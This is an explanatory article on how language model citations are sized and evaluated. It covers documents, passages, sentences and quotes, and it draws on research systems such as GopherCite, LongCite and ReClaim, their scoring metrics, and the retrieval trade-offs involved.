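# Granularity of machine citations: documents, passages, sentences and verbatim quotes

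## What a machine citation points to

A machine citation is a pointer that a language model attaches to part of its answer to direct the reader to a source. Chatbots that search the web produce them, as do tools that answer questions about a company's files or a collection of research papers, usually as a small number or link at the end of a sentence. The pointer can lead to a whole document, a passage, a single sentence, or a verbatim quotation. The size of that piece is the citation unit, or granularity, and it largely determines how much someone must read to check whether the source supports the answer. Smaller units mean less reading but are harder to get right, because the system has to find the right words as well as the right page, and many sound claims rest on facts that no single sentence contains.

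Developers ask models to cite because models write fluent text that is sometimes false (researchers call this hallucination), and the text alone gives no sign of which parts to doubt. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that without a source, users can only believe a claim blindly or check it themselves. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, surveyed 200 people and found that they preferred search engines to uncited chatbots for high-stakes questions, partly because a search engine shows where its information comes from. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, had an early OpenAI system cite sources so that the paid raters who judged its answers during training could assess accuracy without "a difficult and subjective process of independent research".

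A citation lets a reader check whether the source supports the claim, but it does not show where the model got the claim. Some systems write the answer first and then look for sources, a practice called post-hoc citation. Menick and colleagues trained DeepMind's GopherCite to quote its evidence, but even then the quoted text was not guaranteed to be the reason for the answer.

### The "according to" test

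A claim here means a checkable statement in a model's answer, usually one sentence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) provides the usual test of support. A source supports a claim if a reader could truthfully say "according to this source" and then state the claim. Formally, a system supplies a statement *s* and a set *P* of parts of some body of text, and *s* is attributable to *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The parts can be paragraphs, sentences or other units, so the same test works at every citation unit.

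Before the test can be applied, the claim has to make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails because it gives no date. Rashkin and colleagues therefore spell out what the sentence means in its context and test that fuller statement.

The hearer may also have to reason. In one of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes in total. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim concerns the theatrical editions. Only some raters will grant that assumption, because the generic hearer is an idealization and real raters differ in background knowledge and strictness.

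A supported answer can still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, and raters often found its answers plausible and supported even though they seldom counted as truthful. A cited document can describe a fictional world or be wrong. The support rating measures how well an answer fits its source, so somebody still has to judge the source itself.

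### One claim at four units

One example is a claim from Rashkin and colleagues: "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Their evidence is a two-sentence extract from Wikipedia. The first sentence gives Harrison's dates of birth and death and describes his career, in 29 words. The second has 11 words: "His debut solo album was 'Wonderwall Music', released in November 1968." The table shows how a reader checks the claim at each unit of citation.

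| Citation unit | What the reader opens | Words to read | What the reader must find | What the reader must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The whole encyclopedia article | Up to several thousand | The birth date and the release date | Whether February 1943 to November 1968 makes 25 years |
| Passage | The two-sentence extract | 40 | The same dates, now close together | The same sum, and that "his" means Harrison's |
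| Sentence | Two separately cited sentences | 29 + 11 = 40 | One date in each sentence | The same, plus how the two sentences connect |
| Verbatim quote | "George Harrison (25 February 1943" and the sentence about the album | 5 + 11 = 16 | Nothing | The same, plus that the date in brackets is a birth date |

Citing the passage instead of the whole article saves the reader the most work. Citing sentences saves nothing more, because this claim needs both sentences in the passage. If the system cited only the second, more obvious sentence, the claim would fail the test, since that sentence has no birth date and doesn't show who "His" refers to. Verbatim quotes cut the remaining reading by more than half and leave nothing to search for, but they omit the words that explain what the first date is.

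Different claims would give different figures. A passage, or chunk, is a block of consecutive sentences or a fixed number of words that a program cuts from a document in advance, and it is often longer than 40 words. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used 100-word passages in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Citing the two Harrison sentences instead of a passage of that length would give the reader 60 fewer words to read. In the quoting system that Worledge and colleagues built for their study, the quotes averaged 14.5 words and came from snippets of about 1,000 characters, or roughly 160 English words.

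The unit also only partly determines how much text a system cites. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) separates granularity, the size of each piece a system can cite, from citation volume, the total number of source sentences cited for a claim. Three single sentences and one three-sentence paragraph differ in granularity but have the same volume. Small units can still produce long citations. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, numbered every sentence in long documents and let models cite either one sentence or a run of them. GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, cited runs of about six sentences on average, or 220 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The fixed chunks that the sentence numbers were meant to improve on were 128 tokens long.

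### How much of the answer a mark covers

The word "granularity" is used for the answer as well as the source. The answer span is the part of the answer that a citation is meant to support, and it can be a paragraph, a sentence or a few words.

Most systems put citation marks at the end of sentences, which leaves it unclear how much of the text each mark covers. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, noted that a mark after two statements might support both or only the last. They also described a sentence saying that cups can be made of glass or plastic, with one source for each material. A reader who expects each source to support the whole sentence will think both have failed.

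Cao and Wang (2024), in *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, trained and tested models to put citation marks inside sentences, directly after the words each source supports. Wikipedia's editors already do this. In a random sample of 100,000 articles, 85% had at least some citations of this kind, and the share was higher among much-read articles. Cao and Wang take the higher share as a sign that readers value precise marks, but this is weak evidence because popular articles also attract more editors. "Fine-grained" in their title refers to where the marks are placed, since each citation points to a whole source document. In *LongCite* the term refers to the length of the cited text, since the citations point to short pieces of a source but are attached to whole statements.

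Another approach lets the reader choose which part of the answer to check. In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) observe that people usually want to check one detail, and that nobody can predict which. In their example, an answer about whether genetically modified food should carry labels, one sentence combines two points from different sources. The point that consumers "deserve to know what they are eating" comes from an NBC News page, and the point that labels could reduce confusion and distrust comes from an article on the health site STAT. If the citations are at the end of the sentence, a reader interested only in the first point has to go through both sources. In LAQuer, the reader highlights the words in question, and the system looks for the matching stretch of source text.

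It cannot search for the highlighted words as they stand, because they begin with "They". It first rewrites the selection as a complete statement, "Consumers deserve to know what they are eating", and then searches for support for that statement. If the answer already has sentence-level citations, it can search only the text they point to. Rashkin and colleagues met the same pronoun problem when they asked whether "He was 25 years old" could be tested. The problem gets worse as the answer span shrinks, just as the "His" in the Harrison example became a problem when the source text shrank.

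### Precision, recall and F1

Two scores describe how well an answer is cited. Citation precision is the share of cited pieces that are relevant to the claim they accompany. Citation recall measures how fully the cited pieces, taken together, support the claim, averaged over the claims in the answer. A system that cited every page on the web for every claim would have high recall and dreadful precision, which is Liu and colleagues' own illustration of why one score is not enough. Citation F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

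F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system cannot make up for poor recall with excellent precision.

The definitions leave open how to treat partial support, and research groups treat it differently. Suppose an answer makes four claims with five citations. Claim A is that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each half. Claim B has one citation, to a page that supports all of it. Claim C has two citations, one to a page that supports part of the claim and one to an irrelevant page. Claim D is a factual statement with no citation.

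| Claim | Recall, Liu and colleagues | Citations that count, Liu and colleagues | Recall, Zhang and colleagues | Citations that count, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| D | 0 | none given | 0 | none given |
| Whole answer | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2.5/4 = 0.625 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

Liu and colleagues treat a claim as either fully supported or not. A page that supports part of a claim counts towards precision only if the cited pages together support the whole claim and no single page does so alone. Both pages for claim A therefore count and neither page for claim C does, which gives an F1 of 0.55. Zhang and colleagues give half a point of recall for partial support and count any page that supports part of a claim as relevant, so the same answer scores 0.70. F1 figures from different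 papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same scoring rules.

The studies also used different judges. Liu and colleagues used human annotators. Gao and colleagues used a support judge, a model that decides whether cited text supports a claim. It gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and this answer would get the same 0.55 under their rules. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which could also report partial support. They exempted sentences that need no source, such as "In summary", while Liu and colleagues required a citation for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic".

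None of these rules accounts for the size of the cited piece. A model given one long document could cite all of it after every claim and score close to perfectly on both measures. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the average length of the cited snippets alongside F1.

### Three things called coverage

The term "coverage" causes more confusion than any other in this literature because it is used for three different measures. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 70 and declines the rest. Its answers contain 200 claims, of which 180 carry a citation and 120 are fully supported by the cited text. Its coverage is 90% if the term means the share of claims with a citation, 60% if it means the share of claims that the cited text fully supports, and 70% if it means the share of questions answered.

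The 90% is the cited share, the share of claims that carry any citation, whether or not the citation is any good. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a Google dialogue model, reported a similar number under the even more misleading name "citation accuracy". It was the percentage of responses that gave the web addresses of their sources, out of all responses making claims about the world other than well-known facts.

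The 60% is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Worledge and colleagues call this citation coverage, and Liu and colleagues call it citation recall.

GopherCite could reply "I don't know" when a scoring model rated its answer poorly. On a set of short factual questions, raters found 80% of its answers plausible and supported when it had to answer every question, and more than 90% when it attempted only 70% of them. Menick and colleagues call the share of questions attempted, here 70%, "coverage". A high share of supported answers may therefore be partly due to the system skipping hard questions. Cao and Wang instead use "coverage" to mean the share of facts in a reference answer that the model's answer also contains.

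### From links to sentences

The units of citation did not come into use in order of size. WebGPT (December 2021) was a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web through typed commands. One command saved an extract from the current page with the page's title and domain name, and the model wrote its answer from these extracts. LaMDA, a month later, showed users bare links. Menick and colleagues objected that this left users to verify the claims themselves, and GopherCite instead put a short verbatim quote beside each claim.

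The next influential design went back to larger pieces. Gao and colleagues built ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark for scoring citations automatically, around 100-word passages. They chose that length partly because people can check 100 words more easily than a web page, and partly because the model used in most of their experiments could take in only about five such passages at once. That limit has since eased, and by 2024 Zhang and colleagues were working with documents of up to 128,000 tokens. They moved to numbered sentences, arguing among other things that fixed-length chunks often cut sentences in half.

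Research has been slow to adopt smaller units. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. The unit of evidence was the whole document in 43% of them, the paragraph in 40%, the sentence in 12% and the individual token in 2%, though use of the smaller units was growing faster. The survey classes quotation as a style of presentation rather than a unit, and 13% of the papers aimed to quote their evidence. In-line marks appeared in 62%. Schreieder and colleagues searched the literature in February 2025, so the figures miss nearly everything since. They also describe published research, which may differ a good deal from what commercial products do.

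### How often people get it wrong

Human authors, the obvious standard of comparison, are not especially reliable. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in medical publications against their sources. They use "quotation" to mean any statement that an author attributes to a source, verbatim or not. They found that 16.9% of these statements were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of the errors were major (8.0% of all statements), which usually meant that the source did not support the statement at all. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The overall error rate has not improved since research on it began in the 1980s.

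The closest machine equivalent is citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentences. When Liu and colleagues audited four commercial search chatbots in early 2023, it was 74.5%, so about one citation in four failed, against about one in six for the medical authors. Those systems are now outdated, and the comparison is rough even for 2023. Many of the medical studies count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that first appeared elsewhere, but a chatbot audit would normally accept the review as support. Error rates also varied widely between the medical studies, and Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study to find a rate between 5% and 46%. In the chatbot audit, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. There is no equivalent figure for humans, because none of the 46 medical studies counted statements that needed a reference but lacked one.

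## How a model is made to cite at a chosen unit

Developers get citations from a model in four main ways. They number the pieces of source text and ask for the numbers, ask the model to write out a quote beside each claim, have it choose evidence before it writes, or add citations to a finished answer. The choice of method determines whether a quote can contain wrong words and whether the answer can include a claim before any evidence has been found for it.

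The samples in the table answer the question of when George Harrison's first solo album came out. The evidence is the second sentence of the Wikipedia extract in the earlier Harrison example.

| Procedure | Sample output | What is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered sentences | George Harrison released his first solo album in November 1968 [2]. | The reader sees real source text, provided that a sentence 2 exists |
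| Inline quote | `%<November 1968.>%(George Harrison)%[His debut solo album was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968.]%` | The quote is word for word, provided that a program restricts what the model can write |
| Evidence first | According to the citation: His debut solo album was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. We can know that: George Harrison's first solo album came out in November 1968. | The model chose the evidence before it wrote the claim |
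| Post-hoc citation | First pass: George Harrison released his first solo album in November 1968. Second pass: the same sentence with [2] at the end. | The answer is as good as it would have been without citations, provided that the second pass leaves the wording alone |

No procedure guarantees that the source supports the claim. All four samples also leave it unclear who "His" refers to in the cited sentence. The inline format, which comes from GopherCite, addresses this by including the document's title.

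### Numbering passages and sentences

In the simplest procedure, a program numbers each piece of source text and the prompt instructs the model to cite by number. *VeriCite* (2025) uses a typical prompt, which lists the retrieved passages with their numbers and titles and requires at least one citation in each sentence of the answer. To change the citation unit, a developer only has to change what gets a number. Zhang and colleagues numbered sentences, gave the model one worked example, and had it cite consecutive sentences as a range, such as [6-8].

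The model writes only the number and the software fetches the text, so the model cannot misquote. It can still choose the wrong number, or one that doesn't exist. If it is told to cite in every sentence, it also has no way to mark a sentence for which it found no support. *VeriCite* adds a separate check in which a model receives one passage at a time and judges whether the passage helps answer the question, yes or no.

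Models without special training did this rather badly in 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested seven of them on 1,000 questions about long documents, in English and Chinese. The best proprietary models had a citation F1 of about 65 to 67, and small open models often got the format wrong or gave no citation. Having to cite also made the answers worse. GPT-4o scored 69.4 for correctness when it cited as it wrote and 78.2 when it answered without citations.

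The obvious remedy was to train models on good examples, but nobody had a large collection of long documents with answers cited sentence by sentence. Zhang and colleagues built one with a pipeline that works from coarse units to fine ones:

1. A model receives a long document and writes a question about it and an answer, without citations.
2. A search program uses each sentence of the answer to find matching chunks of 128 tokens, about 40 in all. The model divides the answer into statements and cites chunks for each.
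3. The program joins each cited chunk to its neighbors on both sides, so that sentences cut off at the edges become whole again. The model then picks out the sentences that support the statement, or reports that there are none.
4. The program discards any example in which fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation, on the assumption that such an answer came from the model's memory and not from the document.

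From 50,000 documents they obtained 44,600 examples, which they used to train two small open models.

| Model | Citation F1 | Average cited snippet (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 |
| GLM-4 | 65.4 | 169 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 100 |
| LongCite-8B (trained from Llama 3.1 8B) | 72.0 | 85 |
| LongCite-9B (trained from GLM-4-9B) | 69.2 | 91 |

The trained models cited shorter snippets than the proprietary ones and scored higher. They also beat the pipeline that had produced their training data, which scored 65.8 when Zhang and colleagues ran it on the same test. Their answers were 7% and 9% more correct than those of the same base models trained on the same questions and answers without citations. Citing while writing therefore need not make answers worse, though it did in models that had not been trained to do it.

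Searching for individual sentences instead of chunks worked less well. In a variant of the pipeline that did this, the snippets averaged only 48 tokens, but a model trained on the resulting data reached an F1 of 50.1 on a set of real user questions, against 63.6 with the standard data. Zhang and colleagues think the model scored lower because scattered numbers, such as [3][7][15], are harder to learn than a continuous range.

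### Writing the quote inline: GopherCite

GopherCite, from 2022, was one of the first large systems trained to back its answers with quotes. It writes the quote as part of its answer, whereas WebGPT saved extracts with a browsing command. Menick and colleagues built it from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and gave it a fixed syntax in which the claim is followed by the document's title in round brackets and then the quote in square brackets. Percent signs separate the parts, so a program can split them and display the evidence in its own box. Because the claim comes first, developers can score it separately, or supply a claim themselves and let the model complete only the quote. This order also means that the model produces the quote to support an answer it has already written.

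The syntax makes constrained sampling possible. As the language model writes each token inside the square brackets, a program rules out any that would depart from the retrieved documents, so the finished quote has to match text in one of them exactly.

No suitable collection of answers with quotes existed for the supervised stage, so Menick and colleagues put a few examples in Gopher's prompt, had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers, and paid raters to pick out the good ones. This produced about 5,000 training examples without anyone having to write them. They trained Gopher on these for only 60 steps, because longer training would have made its output less varied. Without a program constraining its output, the trained model produced perfect quotes about 75% of the time on new questions.

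**Reward model.** Raters also compared pairs of answers. They judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the evidence supported it, meaning that the quote and title convinced them the whole answer was true. Then they chose the answer they preferred. Menick and colleagues used 33,242 of these pairs to train a smaller reward model, with 7 billion parameters, to predict the raters' choices. They gave it the question, the answer and the quote, but not the rest of the document, so that it scored answers on the same material a user sees. As a result, it could not detect when the next sentence of the document retracted the quoted claim. Menick and colleagues list cherry-picked quotes among the system's weaknesses.

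Menick and colleagues used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning and reranking. In reinforcement learning, they trained GopherCite to write higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from the supervised version. In reranking, they left the model unchanged. The system sent the question to Google Search, gave the model one result at a time to produce up to 64 candidate responses, and showed the user the highest-scoring one.

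Raters then judged the systems on Natural Questions, a set of questions with short factual answers, and ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a set of requests for explanations posted on Reddit. The figures are the percentage of questions whose answers raters found both plausible and supported.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gopher, constrained quotes | not tested | 20.7 |
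| Prompted Gopher, evidence matched afterwards | not tested | 42.1 |
| Supervised model, first response | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| With reinforcement learning, first response | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Human answers and evidence from the dataset | 83.5 | not available |

Reranking accounts for most of the improvement. On Natural Questions, picking the best of 64 responses raised the supervised model's score from 50.4% to 80.0%, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 60.9%. The gains from the two methods did not add together on this dataset, possibly because reinforcement learning made the responses more alike, so reranking had less variety to choose from. The tests had only 115 and 121 questions, and most of the figures have a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so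 the gap between 80.0% and the human score of 83.5% could be chance.

The same scores determined when GopherCite replied "I don't know", and developers could adjust the threshold to set how often this happened. When GopherCite attempted only 70% of the questions, the share of approved answers rose above 80% on ELI5 and, as mentioned earlier, above 90% on Natural Questions. The reward model's scores were better for identifying doubtful answers than the probability GopherCite assigned to its own responses.

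**A genuine quote can still be poor evidence.** The first two rows of the results compare two ways of getting evidence from Gopher before any training. In one, Gopher wrote an answer and a quote under the constraint, so every quote was genuine. In the other, it wrote only an answer, and a simple program found the stretch of source text with the most similar wording. Raters approved 20.7% of the constrained responses and 42.1% of the matched ones. The constraint stops a model from changing words but doesn't help it pick the right passage. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the matched evidence was always two sentences longer than the answer and the program could choose among eight attempts, but those advantages seem unlikely to explain all of a twofold difference.

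The trained system made mistakes of the same kind. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted an article containing that claim. Raters judged that the quote supported the answer but that the answer was not an explanation. When asked on which day the pubs ran dry in a poem, it gave a specific date in 1977 and quoted four lines of verse with no date in them. GopherCite could also give only one quote per answer, so it could not fully support claims that need evidence from two places.

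### Choosing the evidence first

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reverses GopherCite's order, in which the claim comes before the quote. It splits the work into three steps. First, the model copies relevant stretches of text from the source documents, and a program drops any that it can't find in the originals. Next, the model sorts the stretches into groups, one for each sentence of the planned answer. Finally, it writes the answer one sentence at a time, basing each sentence on its group and the text written so far. The stretches in that group become the sentence's citation, so there is no need to search for evidence afterwards.

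The procedure was tested with Google's Gemini on question answering and multi-document summarization, against a version that cited whole documents by number. In question answering, the most efficient form of the procedure, which combined the second and third steps in one call to the model, cut the cited text from 2,153 tokens per sentence to 48. Raters found 94.4% of its sentences fully supported, against 87.6% for whole documents, and needed 35 seconds instead of 59 to check an answer. Every sentence had a citation, whereas the whole-document version left 27% without one. Helpfulness fell slightly, from 4.7 to 4.5 on a five-point scale.

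The results differed for summaries, where checking time fell from 47 seconds to 22 but the share of supported sentences also fell, from 89.3% to 79.9%. When Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 unsupported sentences, they found that about 42% were partly supported, and the missing details were usually in the same source sentence as the cited words or in the one next to it. In the writing step, the model received the documents with the chosen text highlighted and sometimes used details from the surrounding text, so choosing evidence first doesn't ensure that the model uses only that evidence.

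*Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) closed off that route with ReClaim, a system that alternates between evidence and claims. One model receives the question and the retrieved passages and copies one or more sentences from them. A second model writes the next claim and receives only the copied sentences and the claims so far, not the passages. The output looks like the third sample in the table at the start of this section.

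ReClaim uses a constraint like GopherCite's, but it works in whole sentences. A program splits the passages into sentences and stores them as a tree in which sentences with the same opening words share a branch. At each step the model can choose only a token that continues one of the branches. After "His debut solo", for instance, it could choose only "album", unless another source sentence began with the same three words. When the model reaches the end of a branch, it has copied one complete sentence and can start another or move on to the claim. Without the constraint, only 72% to 78% of the evidence that a prompted model wrote matched the passages, close to GopherCite's 75%.

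Hiding the passages greatly increased the share of claims that were supported. On three sets of questions, a support judge accepted an average of 90.7% of ReClaim's claims, compared with 69.2% when Xia and colleagues trained a single model to write both parts with all the passages in view. ChatGPT, prompted to cite numbered passages, scored 66.3%. ReClaim's citations were also about 22% as long as those of a system citing passages.

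ReClaim's gains came with less complete answers. On expert-written questions, its answers contained 14.0% of the key points in the reference answers, compared with 20.5% for ChatGPT. When Xia and colleagues had an untrained model only summarize each piece of evidence, the share of supported claims rose to about 96%, but on one set of factual questions the answers contained only 33.0% of the expected facts, down from 53.5%. A system can improve its support score by staying closer to its source and including less information. ReClaim also more than doubles the length of the output, since the model has to write the evidence as well as the answer. Xia and colleagues warn that it does poorly on conclusions that combine several sources.

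A 2026 paper, *Guidance*, presents a related method that also enforces a citation for each sentence as the model writes. The method first turns the documents into a pool of facts, each split into a beginning and an ending, and uses these to correct the output during generation.

### Matching the notes to the unit

A model can also choose evidence first without a separate call for each step, by making notes before its answer. Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *CoTAR*, tested which kind of notes suits which kind of citation. They distinguished three levels, which they call passage, sentence and span, but these describe how much of the answer a mark covers, not how much of the source it points to. In their example, the answer names a song by the band Tears for Fears and then lists the band's hit singles:

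- At the passage level, the whole answer ends with [1][5].
- At the sentence level, the sentence about the song ends with [1] and the sentence about the singles ends with [5].
- At the span level, brackets enclose the copied words themselves, as in [5 international hit singles], and the words between the brackets are the model's own.

The model's notes came in three kinds, one for each citation level. The model could list the passages that mattered, summarize in sentences what each passage contributed, or copy out the relevant spans. Only the span level requires exact copying.

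Whether notes helped a model copy spans correctly depended on what the notes contained. On a set of questions called QuoteSum, GPT-4, given a few examples, copied 81.2% of its spans correctly without notes and 89.9% when it first copied out the relevant words. With sentence summaries as notes, the figure dropped to 69.7%, probably because the model then copied from its own paraphrase. A developer who wants exact quotes should therefore avoid any intermediate step that rewords the source. Training helped even more. Mistral 7B, a far smaller model that Berchansky and colleagues trained for the task, copied 95.0% of its spans correctly without notes.

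The best citation level differed between models. On citation F1 without notes, GPT-4 scored 82.8 with sentences, 77.1 with spans and 75.4 with one set of marks for the whole answer. The trained Mistral did best with spans, at 87.0. With whole-answer marks, GPT-4's notes slightly improved the answer but slightly lowered citation quality.

### Adding citations afterwards

In post-hoc citation, a program splits the finished answer into claims, searches the sources for each one, and passes the results to a model that inserts the citations. Steps 2 and 3 of Zhang and colleagues' pipeline work this way. The method suits existing answers, including those from models that can't cite, and a developer can change the citation unit without modifying the system that writes the answers.

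When a model writes its answer first and looks for citations afterwards, the answer may contain claims that nothing in the sources supports. Xia and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer from memory and then searched 100 retrieved passages for evidence. The support judge accepted the citations for only 11% to 17% of the sentences. When the model was given five relevant passages to write from, the figure rose to between 32% and 52%, still well below ReClaim's. A larger model would presumably do better, but the search still couldn't find evidence for claims that the sources don't support.

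Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using one model, GLM-4, and varying when it cited, what it had to read and how large the citation units were. "Answer quality" in the table is the correctness of the answers as a percentage of GLM-4's correctness on the same questions without citing.

| When the citations are added | Text the model cites from | F1 with 128-token chunks | F1 with sentences | Answer quality (chunks / sentences) |
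|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer | Whole document | 51.6 | 65.4 | 95% / 95% |
| With the answer | Retrieved pieces only | 72.5 | 79.1 | 87% / 79% |
| Afterwards | Whole document | 47.3 | 57.3 | 100% / 100% |
| Afterwards | Retrieved pieces only | 63.8 | 62.8 | 100% / 100% |
| Afterwards, chunks first and then sentences | Retrieved pieces only | not applicable | 65.8 | 100% |

In every pairing, citing while writing gave better citations but worse answers than citing afterwards. The model with the highest citation F1, 79.1, gave the worst answers. It had received only the individual sentences that a search had matched to the question. On summaries of government reports, that version kept 44% of its answer quality, since a list of matching sentences is a poor basis for summarizing a whole report. The 100% figures depended on GLM-4 not changing the text when it inserted the citation marks,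 and it made no changes.

### The 2025 comparison

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two timings more broadly in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, testing four methods of each kind on four datasets. They favored post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses. Two library experts found every claim properly supported in 78% of post-hoc responses and 69% of generation-time responses. The experts also found citations that were invented or came from outside the permitted sources in 37% of post-hoc responses and 41% of generation-time responses. Both results are poor, but nearly all the methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

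The automatic scores are less clear. Saxena and colleagues compared the citations with a fixed list of correct ones and combined precision and recall into a single score. The table gives that score for the plain retrieval methods, which probably differ mainly in timing, and for the most elaborate method of each kind.

| Dataset | Plain retrieval: during / after | Elaborate method: during / after |
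|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 32 / 34 | 21 / 42 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17 / 9 | 12 / 12 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28 / 27 | 27 / 26 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 77 / 67 | 94 / 77 |

With plain retrieval, citing during writing did about as well as post-hoc citation or better on all four datasets. The evidence for post-hoc citation is therefore the expert ratings and a measure that Saxena and colleagues call coverage, the share of the listed citations that appear in the response. On ALCE, the elaborate post-hoc method reached 75% coverage, and its counterpart that cites during writing reached 37%. But they define recall in almost the same way, and the post-hoc method's recall was only 32%, so it isn't clear what the 75% represents.

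They also conclude that retrieval matters more than timing. This holds on FEVER, where adding retrieval raised the score for citing during writing from 27 to 77. On ALCE, however, a post-hoc method with no retrieval had the highest score, 88, so retrieval can't explain that result.

The scores can't be compared with those of Zhang and colleagues. LongCite-8B has an F1 of 72.0 in their test and a score of 13 in this one, on a dataset with the same name. A support judge can accept any sentence that backs up the claim, but scoring against a fixed list gives no credit for good evidence that isn't on it. The 2025 study also did not vary the citation unit, so it doesn't show whether small units are easier to add during writing or afterwards.

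### Citing less than a sentence

A sentence can include irrelevant material and still lack the context needed to check an answer. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the answer, 1981, also discusses climate change and pollution, and refers only to "the reef". Under the paper's standard, a citation must be as short as possible, readable, and sufficient for checking the answer. Highlighting "1981" alone would therefore not be enough, and the citation consists of the words about 1981 and the nearest earlier clause that names the reef.

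Chen and colleagues annotated 800 question-and-answer pairs by this standard. A single whole sentence was the right citation in 15% of them. In 35%, a sentence would have included irrelevant material, and in the remaining 50% the reader needed two or more separate pieces of text. These shares don't show how often each case arises in practice, because the source datasets were chosen to cover all three, including one built around questions that require several facts. Trimming sentences is not enough when the reader needs several pieces of text, as with the Harrison claim in the first section.

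Chen and colleagues used larger models to generate more training examples and a small scoring model to filter out the bad ones. They then scored each trained model from 0 to 1 on how much the words in its citations overlapped with those the annotators had chosen. Training raised Qwen2.5 7B from 0.46 to 0.73 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.40 to 0.65. LongCite-8B scored 0.53, but its developers had trained it to cite whole sentences, so it was bound to lose points against annotations made of fragments. The measure also does not account for word order or whether the fragments are exact quotes. Chen and colleagues expect their citations to let users verify an answer "at a glance", but they did not measure how long readers took.

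## Finding evidence in documents, passages and sentences

A model can cite a sentence only if that sentence is in the text it receives. In most systems, a search program called the retriever compares the question with every piece of a collection and gives the model the closest matches. The developer chooses the size of these pieces, the retrieval unit, which can differ from the citation unit. For example, a system can search by passage and cite by sentence, or search by sentence and cite the whole document.

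### Why sentences are harder to find

Suppose a collection has 100 documents, each document has 20 passages, each passage has 10 sentences, and a single sentence supports the claim.

| Unit | Pieces to search | Chance that a random pick is right | Wrong pieces ranked above the right one, at one error per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Passage | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 |
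| Sentence | 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 20 |

The last column is more realistic, because no retriever picks at random. It assumes that the retriever ranks one in every 1,000 irrelevant pieces above the right one. If the model receives the top five results, they will almost always include the right document and usually the right passage, but hardly ever the right sentence. When a claim needs two sentences as evidence, the chance of picking both at random is about 1 in 200 million, but if they are in the same document, the chance of picking that document is still 1 in 100.

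The error rate is also likely to rise as the pieces shrink, because a short piece has fewer words to match and often lacks the most useful ones. The sentence about George Harrison's first album begins with "His", so it doesn't match a search for his name. *Dense X Retrieval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, a sentence about the tilt of the Leaning Tower of Pisa that refers to it only as "the tower".

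Tables lose even more context when split. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) describes a document with long financial tables, cut into 800-character pieces. Of the pieces containing numbers, 67.4% did not give the unit, so a reader could not tell thousands from millions. A program fixed this by finding the governing header earlier in the document and copying it into each piece. But about 28% of the pieces still could not be matched to a fiscal year, whatever their size, because the document gave the year only once for a table many pages long.

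A retriever can have trouble finding a relevant sentence in a long piece of text. Many retrievers use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the list is equally long for a sentence and a chapter. One relevant sentence may therefore barely affect a chapter's embedding. Smaller pieces contain less irrelevant text, but they also contain less context and give the retriever more candidates to search.

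### FullCite: the right document but the wrong words

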